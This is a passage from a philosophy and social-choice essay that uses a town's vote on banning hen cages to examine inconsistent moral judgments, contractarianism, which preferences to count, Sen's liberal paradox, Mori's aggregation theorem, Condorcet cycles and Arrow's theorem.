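People may also change the judgment to fit the conduct. In an experiment by Konow that Spiekermann describes, pairs of participants filled the same number of envelopes, but the experimenter credited one member of each pair with more money per envelope. Everyone knew this difference was arbitrary. The better-paid member then divided the pair's earnings and kept 59% on average. Next, the same people divided money between two strangers in the same positions, with nothing at stake for themselves. A comparison group who had not first divided money for themselves split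 the strangers' earnings equally. But among those who had, excluding people whose choices did not fit the theory, 39% gave more to the better-paid stranger. They seem to have adopted this rule to justify what they had just done, not because they had thought more carefully about fairness.

### One contradiction and four ways to resolve it

Suppose that Anna, a resident of the town, holds two views:

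- it would be wrong to keep a dog all its life in a cage too small to turn around in, even if this saved its owner money;
- it is acceptable to keep a hen all its life in a cage too small to open its wings in, because this makes eggs cheap.

Anna believes the dog and the hen would suffer about equally, and when a neighbour asks what makes the difference, she has no answer.

Anna could use reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as working back and forth among one's considered judgments and the principles meant to account for them, revising either until they fit together. She might begin with the principle that it is wrong to make an animal suffer severely for a small saving. The principle fits her view of the dog but not her view of the hen. She could give up her view of the hen, or she could narrow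 the principle to protect only animals that people keep as companions and then test it on a new case. If she also thinks it wrong to cage a stray dog that nobody has ever owned, the narrower principle fails and she has to revise again.

The method does not determine which belief a person should give up. According to an encyclopedia entry also called *Reflective Equilibrium*, the person need not favour any type of belief, and should revise whichever seems least likely to be true after thorough reflection. In the "wide" version of the method, Anna must also make her moral views fit her other beliefs, such as what she knows about how hens feel pain. She may well end up condemning both cages. But a neighbour who starts with the same two views, and is more certain that farming hens is acceptable than of anything about stray dogs, could adopt the companion principle and keep the cages.

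If Anna instead reasons from like cases, she does not need a principle. She takes the case she is surest about and asks whether the other differs from it in any way that matters, much as a court follows a precedent. She is surest about the dog and cannot find a relevant difference, so she has to condemn the hen's cage too. This method's weakness is that the result depends on which case she treats as settled. A farmer who has kept hens for forty years might be surest that caging hens is acceptable, and conclude that people are sentimental about dogs.

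The boxcar experiment suggests that the order of the cases could matter too. People rated the push case almost the same in either order, but those who had just judged it rated the switch case about a point worse on a seven-point scale. If Anna's view of dogs is the firmer of the two, asking her about the dog first may make her harsher about the hen, while asking about the hen first may leave both views unchanged. This is a guess, since the experimenters did not ask about animals.

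Anna could also keep only her considered judgments, which Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, defines as judgments made under idealised circumstances and without errors. This filtering is usually the first step of reflective equilibrium, but it may remove a contradiction by itself. If Anna accepted the hen's cage only because she was worrying about her food bill, she can discard that view and keep her view of the dog. But perhaps she formed her view of the dog while her own dog was asleep on her feet. If affection distorts judgment as much as worry about money does, she has to discard that view too, which leaves her with no view about either animal. If both views pass the test, she still has a contradiction.

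Many philosophers also count a judgment as considered only if the person holds it with confidence. In the Swedish survey, people with stronger opinions were more likely to notice a reversal. But so many people missed reversals of their most extreme answers that confidence is not a reliable filter. The philosophers' results suggest that a short period of reflection is not reliable either.

An economist might ignore Anna's reasoning and treat her choices as the result of consistent preferences plus error. In this model Anna has a stable ranking of the options, but she sometimes chooses against it because she is tired, distracted or confused. If she follows her ranking more often than not, the economist can recover it by observing enough choices. A later section examines an argument by Robin Hanson that relies on this kind of model.

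Suppose the economist has records of 20 choices between a dog's comfort and money, and 20 between a hen's comfort and money. Anna chose the dog's comfort all 20 times, but the hen's comfort only 5 times. If the economist assumes that she puts the same value on any animal's comfort, she favoured the animal in 25 choices out of 40. On that assumption, the other 15 are errors, and Anna is really against the cages. If the economist assumes instead that she can value dogs and hens differently, only the 5 choices for the hen's comfort are errors, and Anna accepts the cages.

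The conclusion also depends on how many choices of each kind are observed. Anna buys eggs far more often than she decides anything about dogs. If the record included 60 choices about hens, in the same proportions as before, she would have favoured money 45 times and animals 35 times (20 times for dogs and 15 for hens). An economist who assumed that she places a single value on all animals would then conclude that her concern for dogs was the error.

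Anna could therefore end up condemning the hens' cages, accepting them or having no opinion, without learning anything new about hens. This could easily change what the town chooses. Suppose a ban needs two-thirds of the votes, and 600 people support it while 400 oppose it, including 100 who hold Anna's two views. If those 100 come to condemn the cages, the ban passes by 700 votes to 300. If they accept the cages, it fails with 600 votes to 400. If they have no opinion and abstain, it passes with 600 of the 900 votes, exactly two-thirds.

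### Whether moral choices fit a stable ranking

The preferences-plus-error model would be easier to defend if people's moral choices followed a stable ranking, and there is some evidence that they do. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked participants to judge several versions of a dilemma in which saving more soldiers meant sacrificing more civilians. Participants could choose a compromise that sacrificed some of the civilians. Their judgments satisfied the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preferences, a strict test that people fail if their choices imply a circular ranking.

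The psychologist Joshua Greene replied that his theory, in which two mental processes compete to produce moral judgments, also allows for compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answer in *Reply to Greene* (2023) that his theory cannot explain why the compromises were so consistent. Either way, a person can be consistent about one dilemma and still answer differently when the wording changes or a month goes by.

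Another difficulty is that a person's answers may vary either because she has a single ranking and makes mistakes, or because she has several rankings and uses whichever one comes to mind. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for both in five AI language models. They asked each model which of two moral violations was worse, such as a betrayal of loyalty or an act of cruelty, using 12 sets of examples. They also report that a recent study by Regenwetter and colleagues found human moral judgments to be transitive.

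Of the 60 resulting sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking if the model had to follow it at least half the time for each pair, but only 8 did if the threshold was nine times in ten. Only 13 fitted a mixture of several rankings. When the researchers averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking. For three of those four, however, the averaged ranking didn't match any ranking the model had followed in a single set.

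This is a reason for caution about how researchers find people's moral rankings, not evidence that people lack them. Wasson and colleagues could read the probability of each answer directly from the language models, whereas researchers who study people have to estimate it from repeated answers. Averaging those answers could produce a tidy ranking that the person never used.

Researchers can also ask people the same question again some days later. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in things like number of children, past crimes and expected years of life. Each person attended three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to the same comparison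 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison was hard.

A rate of 6% could well be carelessness, but if people had fixed rankings and made random mistakes, their answers should be about as similar after two weeks as after two days. Keswani and colleagues estimated how each person made decisions in each session, and found that a person's estimates differed more when the sessions were further apart. Some people had begun to consider fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. Someone who has reconsidered whether past crimes should count has not made an error, so it would be a mistake to treat their earlier and later answers as noisy measurements of one preference. The answers alone do not show whether a given person reconsidered or just got tired.

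### Telling an error from a preference

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation can separate preferences from errors. They ask how an AI system could learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any observer. Let π be what a person would do in every situation. Let *R* be her preferences, written as a score for each possible action. Let *p* be the way she turns preferences into actions, including her biases and mistakes. Then *p*(*R*) = π. The observer sees only π and has to work out both *p* and *R*.

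Any set of preferences can fit a person's behavior if we assume the right mistakes. Suppose −*p* is a way of choosing that does with any preferences what *p* would do with the opposite ones. Then applying −*p* to the reversed preferences −*R* produces the same behavior, π, as applying *p* to *R*. So if Anna wants cheap eggs and shops sensibly, she behaves exactly like someone who wants expensive eggs and always does the opposite of what would get them. Watching Anna for longer can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same choices in every situation.

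The usual scientific preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out the absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it is about as simple as the sensible one, because reversing both the preferences and the way of choosing adds almost nothing to the length of a description. They also argue that other absurd explanations are simpler still, such as one in which Anna has no preferences and just does what she does, because a sensible explanation has to include which biases she has and how strong each one is. They support this second claim with informal arguments and call it a conjecture.

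Physicists also explain what they observe by combining laws and starting conditions, and someone could always construct an absurd pair that fits the same observations. Nobody concludes from this that physics is impossible, so one might object that the argument proves too much. But predicting what Anna will buy does not require separating her preferences from her errors either. The separation matters only for giving Anna what she really prefers, or for counting it towards what society prefers, because the sensible explanation and its reverse then call for opposite policies.

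A better reply is that people do this all the time. They can tell that a friend who locked himself out did not want to spend the evening on the doorstep, and they mostly agree with one another about such things. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions because observation alone cannot supply them, and they hope that a few modest ones, together with enough data, would be sufficient.

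That hope seems reasonable for many purposes. If we assume that people do not systematically pursue the opposite of what they want, we can dismiss the possibility that Anna secretly wants expensive eggs. Hardly anyone would object to that assumption, or to disregarding a purchase by someone who misread the label.

Anna's contradiction is harder to resolve because both remaining explanations are sensible. Perhaps she cares about hens as much as she does about dogs and buys caged eggs out of habit. Or perhaps she cares very little about hens and feels a passing sympathy when someone mentions their cages. To choose between these explanations, an observer has to decide whether habit hides or reveals what a person values, and people disagree about that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people disagreed about which choice was rational in a given problem, and some changed their minds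 after hearing an argument for the other side. Observers will be tempted to judge Anna by their own view of cages, calling her purchases the error if they think cages are cruel and her sympathy the error if they think cages are harmless.

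## Self-interest as a source of moral agreement and as something to count or exclude

Suppose an observer could establish what everyone in the town, including Anna, really prefers. Many of those preferences would be self-regarding, or about what a person wants for her own life. A farm owner wants to keep his income, and a shopper with three children wants cheap eggs. Some philosophers think morality arises from such preferences, because self-interested people do better if they all accept some rules. But people also have other-regarding preferences, about how the lives of others should go, and anyone who combines a society's choices has to decide whether to count them.

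### Why a self-interested person might accept moral rules

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, contractarians hold that moral norms get their force from mutual agreement, and that even people who care mainly about themselves have reason to agree to them. David Gauthier's *Morals by agreement* (1986), which gives the most complete modern version of this theory, starts from situations in which everyone does worse if each person directly pursues her own interest.

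Two egg farmers, Ruth and Omar, have neighbouring farms. Disinfecting one farm costs its owner $3,000 a year and reduces losses from bird disease by $2,000 on each farm. If both farmers disinfect, each spends $3,000 and avoids $4,000 in losses, a gain of $1,000. But whatever Omar does, Ruth is $1,000 better off if she doesn't disinfect, because she saves $3,000 and loses $2,000. The same is true of Omar, so neither disinfects and both miss the gain. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Free riding in the egg shop is a version of it with many players.

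A promise alone does not help, because each farmer would gain $1,000 by breaking it. Gauthier argues that a rational person would become a "constrained maximiser", someone who keeps agreements with others of the same kind and refuses to cooperate with cheats.

Whether this benefits people depends on how well they can judge one another. Suppose half the farmers in the county are trustworthy, half would cheat if they could, and each meets one other farmer at random. Two trustworthy farmers recognise each other 90% of the time, and a cheat fools a trustworthy farmer 20% of the time. A trustworthy farmer then has a 45% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 10% chance of losing $1,000, for an average gain of $350. A cheat has a 10% chance of gaining $2,000, for an average gain of $200. But if cheats fooled trustworthy farmers 40% of the time, cheats would average $400 and trustworthy farmers only $250.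 Gauthier's argument is therefore more convincing for a small town, where people know one another, than for a city of strangers.

The farmers also have to agree on terms. In 1986 Gauthier called the share of a possible gain that a person gives up her relative concession, and he thought that rational bargainers would make the largest such concession as small as possible. Suppose Ruth and Omar want to build a shared cold store and cannot pay each other compensation. Ruth could gain at most $9,000 a year, if the store were next to her farm, and Omar at most $3,000, if it were next to his. At one site between the farms, Ruth would gain $6,000 and Omar $1,500, so she would give up a third of her possible gain and he would give up half of his. At a second site, Ruth would gain $3,000 and Omar $2,000, so she would give up two-thirds and he would give up a third. They choose the first site, because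 at any other site one of them would give up more than half.

By 2013 Gauthier no longer saw morality as the result of bargaining between people who each maximise their own gains. He described rational people as cooperators who never waste a benefit that someone could have without making anyone else worse off, and who choose the terms that make the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. Ruth and Omar would still pick the same site, because a farmer who gives up half of a possible gain keeps the other half.

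All these gains depend on where the parties start. If Omar had been polluting Ruth's stream, he could demand a better deal in return for stopping. Gauthier rules this out with a condition adapted from John Locke, that nobody may start from a position gained by making others worse off. But if the condition is justified by its fairness, fairness comes before the agreement rather than resulting from it. Gauthier gives a strategic reason instead, that people will not keep to terms others forced on them. That seems much less true when the victims have no way to make trouble.

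Jean Hampton raised a different problem, originally about Thomas Hobbes. Whatever stops people from cooperating before they make a contract will presumably stop them from keeping it afterwards. Gauthier relies on people changing their dispositions, which many commentators doubt, and a farmer who became honest out of self-interest would have a reason to stop once honesty no longer served that interest. Hampton thought people without some natural inclination to morality would probably fail. Nicholas Southwood adds that a cheat in Gauthier's theory has no reason to feel guilty, only to be annoyed with himself for acting irrationally.

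Nobody in the town ever took part in Gauthier's bargain, and Ronald Dworkin argued against theories of this type that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement at all. Some contractarians reply that the imagined bargain is a thought experiment to find out what rationality requires. This is reasonable, but contractarians who say it give up the constitutive claim, because the rules would then bind the residents because it is rational to follow them, whether or not the town chose them.

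### Harman's bargain between the strong and the weak

Gilbert Harman argued in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975) that societies do strike moral bargains, mostly without saying so. People intend to act in certain ways provided that others do too, and they adjust these intentions to one another over time. As evidence, Harman pointed out that most people think the duty not to harm others is much stricter than the duty to help them. They think it would be monstrous to kill a stranger for $5,000, but not to keep $5,000 that could have saved a stranger's life.

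Harman explained this by differences in power and wealth. Suppose that under a strict duty to help anyone in need, a rich resident would give $5,000 a year and expect to receive help worth $100, while a poor resident would give $100 and receive $1,000. Only the poor resident would want this duty. But both want a rule against theft and violence, because anyone can be robbed or attacked. The rich need the poor to accept that rule, so the poor can demand something in exchange. The likely compromise is a strict duty not to harm and a weak duty to help, perhaps only when helping requires little sacrifice.

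Harman's explanation is plausible, but there are others. A resident can avoid harming any of her neighbours by staying at home, but she could not help all of them in a lifetime. People might therefore be stricter about harming than about helping even in a society of equals. Comparing societies could test Harman's explanation, which implies that duties to help should be stricter where power and wealth are more equal.

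Even if Harman is right about where the distinction came from, a resident who learns that her duty to the poor is so small because the rich had more bargaining power might well conclude that it ought to be larger. Harman would answer that judgments about what someone morally ought to do make sense only in relation to an agreement that the person accepts. She could try to renegotiate the agreement, but she could not call it mistaken by a standard independent of any agreement. Harman's view is close to the constitutive claim, with a tacit bargain in place of a vote, and the result openly depends on who had more power when the bargain was made.

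### Those with nothing to bargain with

A party to such a bargain gets something only if the others gain from its cooperation or fear its resistance. The town's hens cannot make or keep an agreement, and the farms get their eggs without one. People who will live in the town a century from now cannot offer today's residents anything. Some people with severe disabilities can neither return the benefits they need nor threaten anyone.

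Contractarians have tried hardest to answer the objection about disability. Lawrence Becker argues that most disabled people already contribute to society or could with some accommodation, so providing it is in everyone's interest. For the rest, he proposes a form of social insurance, which healthy people have reason to buy because they might become disabled themselves.

But healthy people know they are healthy. Suppose care costs $50,000 a year, 10 of the town's 1,000 adults already need it, and each of the others has a one-in-1,000 chance of needing it. Equal premiums would be about $550, but a premium based only on a healthy resident's own risk would be about $50. A self-interested healthy resident would refuse to pay the extra $500. She might agree if she bargained without knowing her own condition, but Gauthier's bargainers know everything about themselves.

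Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers argue that disabled people can contribute by trusting those who care for them. Agreements are easier to enforce where people trust one another, so everyone benefits. Their account includes more people in the bargain but leaves out anyone whose disability prevents them from deciding to trust. It also assumes that people who cooperate lose their inclination to cheat, the same assumption that critics question in Gauthier.

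Animals could get protection through the people who care about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example, based on Andrew Cohen's work, in which Bob will make a contract with Jane only if she recognises duties to his dog, Rosko. Jane then owes something to the dog as well as to Bob. The 600 supporters of the ban could insist on similar terms for hens. But the animals' protection would then depend on what the bargainers happen to care about, as Julia Tanner points out, so a stray dog that none of them cared about would have no protection.

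Gauthier cannot easily use this solution, because his bargainers take no interest in one another's interests. He assumes this because he wants to show that even such people have reason to be moral. Susan Dimock gives another reason to leave affection out, that others can exploit it. Many cultures raise women to put other people's well-being before their own, and a woman who bargained with those preferences might accept terms that no one should offer her. Donald Hubin objects that real people care about others, so they may not comply with terms that suit only people who don't.

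Some bargains are made to exclude people. Charles Mills argued that white people had made a largely implicit contract to enforce white supremacy, and Carole Pateman argued that men had made a similar one to enforce patriarchy. Gauthier's theory implies that both arrangements are irrational, since the excluded people can cooperate to everyone's benefit. It is right to condemn these arrangements, but this is an odd reason to do so, because it would not apply to people whose cooperation benefited no one.

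### Sympathy and commitment

If a bargain among self-interested people leaves so many without protection, it matters how the rest of us care about them. In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. Someone who cannot sleep for thinking about the hens feels sympathy, because their suffering makes her own life worse. If she sleeps well but thinks the cages are wrong and is ready to do something about them, even if that leaves her worse off, she has a commitment.

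Suppose two residents would each pay up to $20 a year for the ban, one out of sympathy and the other out of commitment. They would vote the same way and give the same answer in an economist's survey. But the ban makes the first resident feel better, while the second gains nothing herself and pays more for eggs. An economist who counts the full $40 as a benefit to the residents treats the second resident's moral judgment as a personal gain. Woolley's estimate of $17 a year could include any mixture of the two motives.

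Sen objected to using a single ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, judgments about what should happen and actual choices. Such a ranking can accommodate sympathy well enough, because a sympathetic person who helps someone else also helps herself, but it can't accommodate commitment, which can lead someone to knowingly choose what is worse for her. The dictators who shared money only when they knew the facts may have acted from neither sympathy nor commitment. Commitment would also explain how Ruth and Omar could keep their promises without constantly calculating, but Gauthier cannot assume it, because he is trying to derive moral motives from self-interest.

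### Which preferences belong in the total

The economist John Harsanyi argued that each person has two sets of preferences (essay reprinted in Sen and Williams 1982, *Utilitarianism and beyond*). Her personal preferences guide her everyday behaviour and favour herself, her family and her friends. Her moral preferences, which Harsanyi had earlier called ethical, are those she has in the rare moments when she forces herself to be impartial and give everyone's interests the same weight. She can find them by asking what she would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone in the town.

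For Harsanyi, the good of society is the total or average satisfaction of people's personal preferences. A person's moral preferences are her judgment about this measure, so they are not counted in it. If a farm owner would lose income from the ban but favours it when he thinks impartially, Harsanyi would count the lost income and leave out the impartial judgment.

Harsanyi also excluded personal preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. This is consistent with his view that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for that person. A sadist may well benefit from someone else's pain, but Harsanyi denied that this benefit is part of the good of society.

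Someone still has to identify the antisocial preferences, and Harsanyi acknowledged that he had no clear criterion for telling legitimate interests from illegitimate ones. Suppose 50 of the ban's supporters care nothing for hens and want to see the wealthy farm owners brought down. Their preferences don't count if they come from resentment, but perhaps they do if these residents think the owners made their money unjustly. The residents may not know which motive they have, and an observer trying to decide would need a view about whether the owners' wealth was unjust.

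Dworkin instead distinguished what people want for themselves from what they want others to have, which he called personal and external preferences. Imagine two patients, Karim and Luke, who both need the only free hospital bed. Each wants it for himself, so the count is one to one. Then three healthy bystanders say Luke should have it because they are prejudiced against people like Karim. If we count their preferences too, Luke wins four to one, although neither patient's need has changed. Dworkin objected that this counts Luke's interest more than once, once because he wants the bed and again because others want him to have it.

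The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody is counted twice, because each of the five people has one preference, and that ignoring the bystanders would count them too little. Hart seems right about the arithmetic, but the result is troubling because Karim's chance of treatment depends on what other people think of him.

If the three bystanders were Luke's loving sisters, the count would again be four to one, and Karim would lose because he had no family in the room. Dworkin's rule excludes the sisters' preferences as well as the bigots'. Harsanyi would exclude only the bigots' preferences, since affection for a brother is an ordinary personal preference.

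Economists have mostly avoided the question of whether to count preferences about other people by assuming that people care only about themselves. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, quotes Marc Fleurbaey's explanation that they ignore altruism and jealousy so that no one's share depends on who happens to be loved or hated. Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness think this is hard to reconcile with economists' commitment to respecting people's preferences, since experiments show that many people care about fairness and equality. Manski agrees that analysts should include such preferences, and accepts that some people may want more inequality, or discrimination against groups they dislike.

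Manski also proves a general version of the free-riding argument. If a person's concern for others is separate from her concern for herself, and she cannot noticeably affect society on her own, she will make the same private choices as a selfish person. A record of such choices therefore leaves out most of what people want for others, even if no one decided to exclude it.

Excluding other-regarding preferences protects Karim but would be very bad for the hens. Nearly all the support for the ban comes from what residents want for the hens, while most of the opposition comes from what residents want for themselves. If the town counts only self-regarding preferences and gives hens no standing, the ban loses almost all its support, and the cages would stay even if all 1,000 adults thought them cruel. Anyone who excludes other-regarding preferences and cares about hens therefore has to give the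 hens standing of their own.

### Sen's liberal paradox

A society might try to respect everyone's choices about their own lives and also respect any preference that everyone shares. Sen proved in 1970 that it can't always do both. His example was a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which one of two people, Prude and Lewd, could read. Their rankings are:

| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
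| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

Prude would rather read the book himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would get even more enjoyment from making Prude read it.

If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, only Prude's reading is affected, so society should defer to him and rank "nobody" above "Prude". If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, society should defer to Lewd and rank "Lewd" above "nobody". But both of them prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle society must rank "Prude" above "Lewd". Society's ranking is therefore circular, with "Prude" above "Lewd", "Lewd" above "nobody", and "nobody" above "Prude", so every option ranks below another.

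Prude and Lewd could agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't. Both would prefer this to Lewd reading it. But each would then be tempted to cheat, and someone would have to check that Prude was really reading and not just turning the pages. A society that enforced such contracts would hardly be respecting private life.

Sen and Williams question the Pareto principle instead. If a man does not want to read a book, but wants even more strongly that a woman should not read it, the second wish is not morally more important just because it is stronger. He has a right to decide what he reads, but not what she reads. Tuzet, in *Preferences, Self-Regarding and Other-Regarding*, tries to save a version of the Pareto principle by distinguishing people's preferences about themselves from their preferences about others. If we count only what each wants to read himself, Prude and Lewd both prefer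 that Lewd have the book.

### What follows from deferring to each person

Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, keeps the deference to personal choice, gives up the Pareto principle and works out what society's ranking must then look like. In Mori's model, a social outcome *x* lists what happens to each person. People rank lotteries over these outcomes by expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results.

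Mori assumes that nobody cares whether luck in their own life coincides with luck in other people's. If Prude and Lewd each have a 50% chance of catching flu, Prude does not mind whether they would catch it together or separately. Peter Fishburn proved in 1965 that each person's utility then splits into two parts:

*u*ᵢ(*x*) = *s*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + *o*ᵢ(*x*₋ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is person *i*'s self-regarding utility, which depends on what happens to *i*, and *o*ᵢ is the other-regarding part, which depends on what happens to everyone else.

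Mori then imposes a condition called individual sovereignty. If two lotteries differ only in what they mean for one person, society must rank them as that person does. The theorem is that society's utility must be a weighted sum of the self-regarding parts alone:

*u*₀(*x*) = *w*₁*s*₁(*x*₁) + *w*₂*s*₂(*x*₂) + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ(*x*ₙ), with every weight above zero.

The reasoning is fairly short:

1. When two lotteries differ only in what happens to Prude, the other-regarding part of Prude's utility is the same in both. Prude ranks them by his self-regarding utility, so society must too.
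2. Some lotteries differ only in whether Prude's luck coincides with other people's. Prude is indifferent between them, so society must be as well. That is possible only if a given change in Prude's life is worth the same to society whatever is happening to everyone else.
3. Society can move from any outcome to any other by changing one life at a time. The total difference is the sum of those separate changes, and each is measured by the self-regarding utility of the person whose life changes.

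In the book example, suppose Prude loses 1 point if he reads the book and 3 if Lewd does, while Lewd gains 1 point if he reads it and 3 if Prude does. These numbers fit the rankings in the table. If we add up all the points, Prude reading it scores 2, nobody reading it scores 0, and Lewd reading it scores −2. The best outcome is then for Prude to read a book he doesn't want to read and for Lewd to go without a book he does. If we add up only the self-regarding points, Lewd reading it comes first whatever the weights, even though both men would rather Prude read it.

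Mori's condition is much stronger than the one in Sen's proof, which let each person decide between just one pair of options. It would rule out a seatbelt law if only the passenger's own safety were at stake, even if everyone else in the country wanted the law. Mori's theorem applies to Karim and Luke if the hospital may leave its bed empty. But if the hospital must give the bed to one of them, individual sovereignty places no restriction on who should have it, because Karim's outcome never changes without Luke's changing too. Mori notes that the same problem arises when there are exactly as many houses as people, or school places as students.

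### How other-regarding preferences can set the weights

The theorem does not fix the weights, and Mori proposes to take them from what people want for one another. If a resident is indifferent between a certain benefit to Luke and a 50% chance of a benefit to Karim, she values Karim's benefit twice as much as Luke's. Society's ratio between the two benefits is then the geometric mean of everyone's ratios, which for *n* people is the *n*th root of the product of their ratios.

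An ordinary average would give inconsistent results. If one person values Karim's benefit twice as much as Luke's and another values it half as much, the average ratio is 1.25 whether we compare Karim to Luke or Luke to Karim, so each one's benefit would count for more than the other's. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions. Mori proves that, with at least three people, the geometric mean is the only method that meets three conditions: society must follow any preferences that everybody shares, it must ignore who holds which preferences, and a decision that affects only some people must depend only on preferences about those people.

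This proof requires each person to care at least slightly about everyone else, and to want for others what those others want for themselves. Mori calls the assumption strong. Anyone who wishes another person harm does not meet it, and neither does Prude, who wants Lewd not to read what Lewd wants to read.

Prejudice can return through the weights even if nobody is malicious. Suppose Karim and Luke each give their own need twice the weight of the other's, and the three bystanders give Luke's need eight times the weight of Karim's. Society then weights Luke's need more than Karim's by the fifth root of 2 × ½ × 8 × 8 × 8, or about 3.5. Karim would have to benefit about that many times as much as Luke to get the bed, which is not much better for him than losing by four votes to one. Mori acknowledges that society would inherit people's prejudices about race, gender or class, and would favour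 people with many friends. Mori suggests that if real legislatures weigh people in something like this way, that is a reason to have courts and constitutions that respond less directly to what people prefer.

Mori's society can also reject a change that every member wants, as an extension of one of Mori's examples shows. Ben gives full weight to himself, Carla and Dev. Carla and Dev each give full weight to themselves and Ben, but only an eighth to each other. Society takes the geometric mean of the weights each person receives, which is 1 for Ben and a half each for Carla and Dev. Now consider a policy that takes 1 point from Ben and gives Carla and Dev 0.95 each. Ben scores it at +0.9, and Carla and Dev each score it at about +0.07, so all three are in favour. Society scores it at −0.05 and rejects it.

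### What follows from respecting unanimity

Eden and Piacquadio (2025), in *The Ethical Mirror*, start instead from the Pareto principle, which requires a social ranking to respect unanimous preferences, and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They ask whether people's ethical views are informative about what is ethical, and show that any social ranking that satisfies the principle must closely mirror those views. If people dislike income inequality among strangers, for example, society's attitude to inequality must stay within tight bounds set by theirs. If people are paternalistic about one another's choices, society must be paternalistic too.

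Mori describes a similar model to the one above, in which each person's utility is the sum of a self-regarding part and an other-regarding part. In the simplest case, where society adds up everyone's utility, the other-regarding parts dominate. This is because what happens to one resident of the town counts once in her own self-regarding utility but can also count in the other-regarding utility of 999 neighbours. If they all want her to wear a seatbelt, and each cares one hundredth as much about it as she does, their preferences outweigh hers by about ten to one. In a country of millions, her own preference would have almost no effect on the total.

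This result connects people's ethical views with what is ethical through the Pareto principle, which Eden and Piacquadio apply to preferences that already include ethical views. Someone who thinks a whole society could be wrong about inequality has no reason to accept the principle in that form, so the result doesn't give them a reason to accept the evidential claim. For anyone who does accept the principle, the result shows how much else it commits them to.

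Accepting Mori's condition means accepting that a change can be worse for society even though every member prefers it. It also means giving up shared moral convictions as a reason for policy, except as a source of weights, so the town could ban cages out of concern for hens only if it counted the hens among its members. Under the Pareto principle, the town can ban the cages for the hens' sake. But it must also let the neighbours decide about seatbelts, and the principle itself gives no reason to ignore the bystanders at the hospital.

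Mori's condition is especially hard for a defender of the constitutive claim to accept. If the good is whatever society chooses, it is hard to see how something could be bad when everyone in society chooses it. Most of a society's moral judgments are also about how people should treat others, so a total that excludes them measures how well people get what they want for themselves. That may be a good theory of the good, but it doesn't define the good by society's moral judgments. The defender therefore has more reason to accept the Pareto principle and count other-regarding preferences, including the three that kept Karim from getting the bed. If she then wants to exclude those three because prejudice is wrong, she needs a reason it is wrong that does not depend on the count.

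## How consistent people can produce an inconsistent society

Suppose the town has settled whose preferences count and has decided to include what residents want for others as well as for themselves. Suppose also that every resident has a transitive ranking and none of Anna's contradictions. The town as a whole may still have no consistent ranking, and what it "chooses" will then depend on how the council combines the residents' rankings.

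### Condorcet's cycle

So far the council has compared a ban on cages with doing nothing. If it adds a third option, a tax on eggs from caged hens, the 1,000 adults might divide into three groups with these rankings:

| | 300 abolitionists | 300 reformers | 400 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | ban | tax | nothing |
| Middle | nothing | ban | tax |
| Worst | tax | nothing | ban |

The abolitionists think a tax is worse than doing nothing because it would let people pay for permission to be cruel. The reformers want fewer hens in cages but don't want to stop poor households from buying the cheapest eggs. The opponents want cheap eggs and would rather pay a tax on them than be unable to buy them.

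The ban still beats doing nothing by 600 votes to 400. But doing nothing beats the tax by 700 to 300, and the tax beats the ban by the same margin. The majority's ranking is therefore circular, although every resident's ranking is transitive. Condorcet described this pattern in 1785.

The order of the votes now decides the result. If the council first puts the ban against the tax, the tax wins and then loses to doing nothing. If it starts with the ban against doing nothing, the ban wins and then loses to the tax. Whichever option the council saves for the last vote will win, so the clerk who writes the agenda can choose the town's policy.

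Other voting methods avoid the cycle but do not all produce the same winner. If each resident votes only for a favourite, doing nothing wins with 400 votes. Doing nothing also wins under the Borda count, which gives three points to a voter's first choice, two to the second and one to the third. Doing nothing scores 2,100, the tax 2,000 and the ban 1,900. Under approval voting, residents tick every option they find acceptable. If the abolitionists tick only the ban and everyone else ticks their top two, the tax wins with 700 ticks.

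### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings could meet five conditions that seem hard to reject:

- The rule works for every possible combination of transitive rankings.
- It always produces a complete and transitive ranking for society.
- It satisfies the Pareto principle.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or independence for short.
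- Nobody is a dictator, whose preference between any two options always becomes society's.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on each pair of options fails only the second, because it can produce cycles. The Borda count fails independence. Suppose the abolitionists come to think that the tax is better than nothing, though still worse than the ban. Nobody has changed how they rank the ban against doing nothing, but the score for doing nothing falls to 1,800 while the ban stays at 1,900, so the ban moves ahead.

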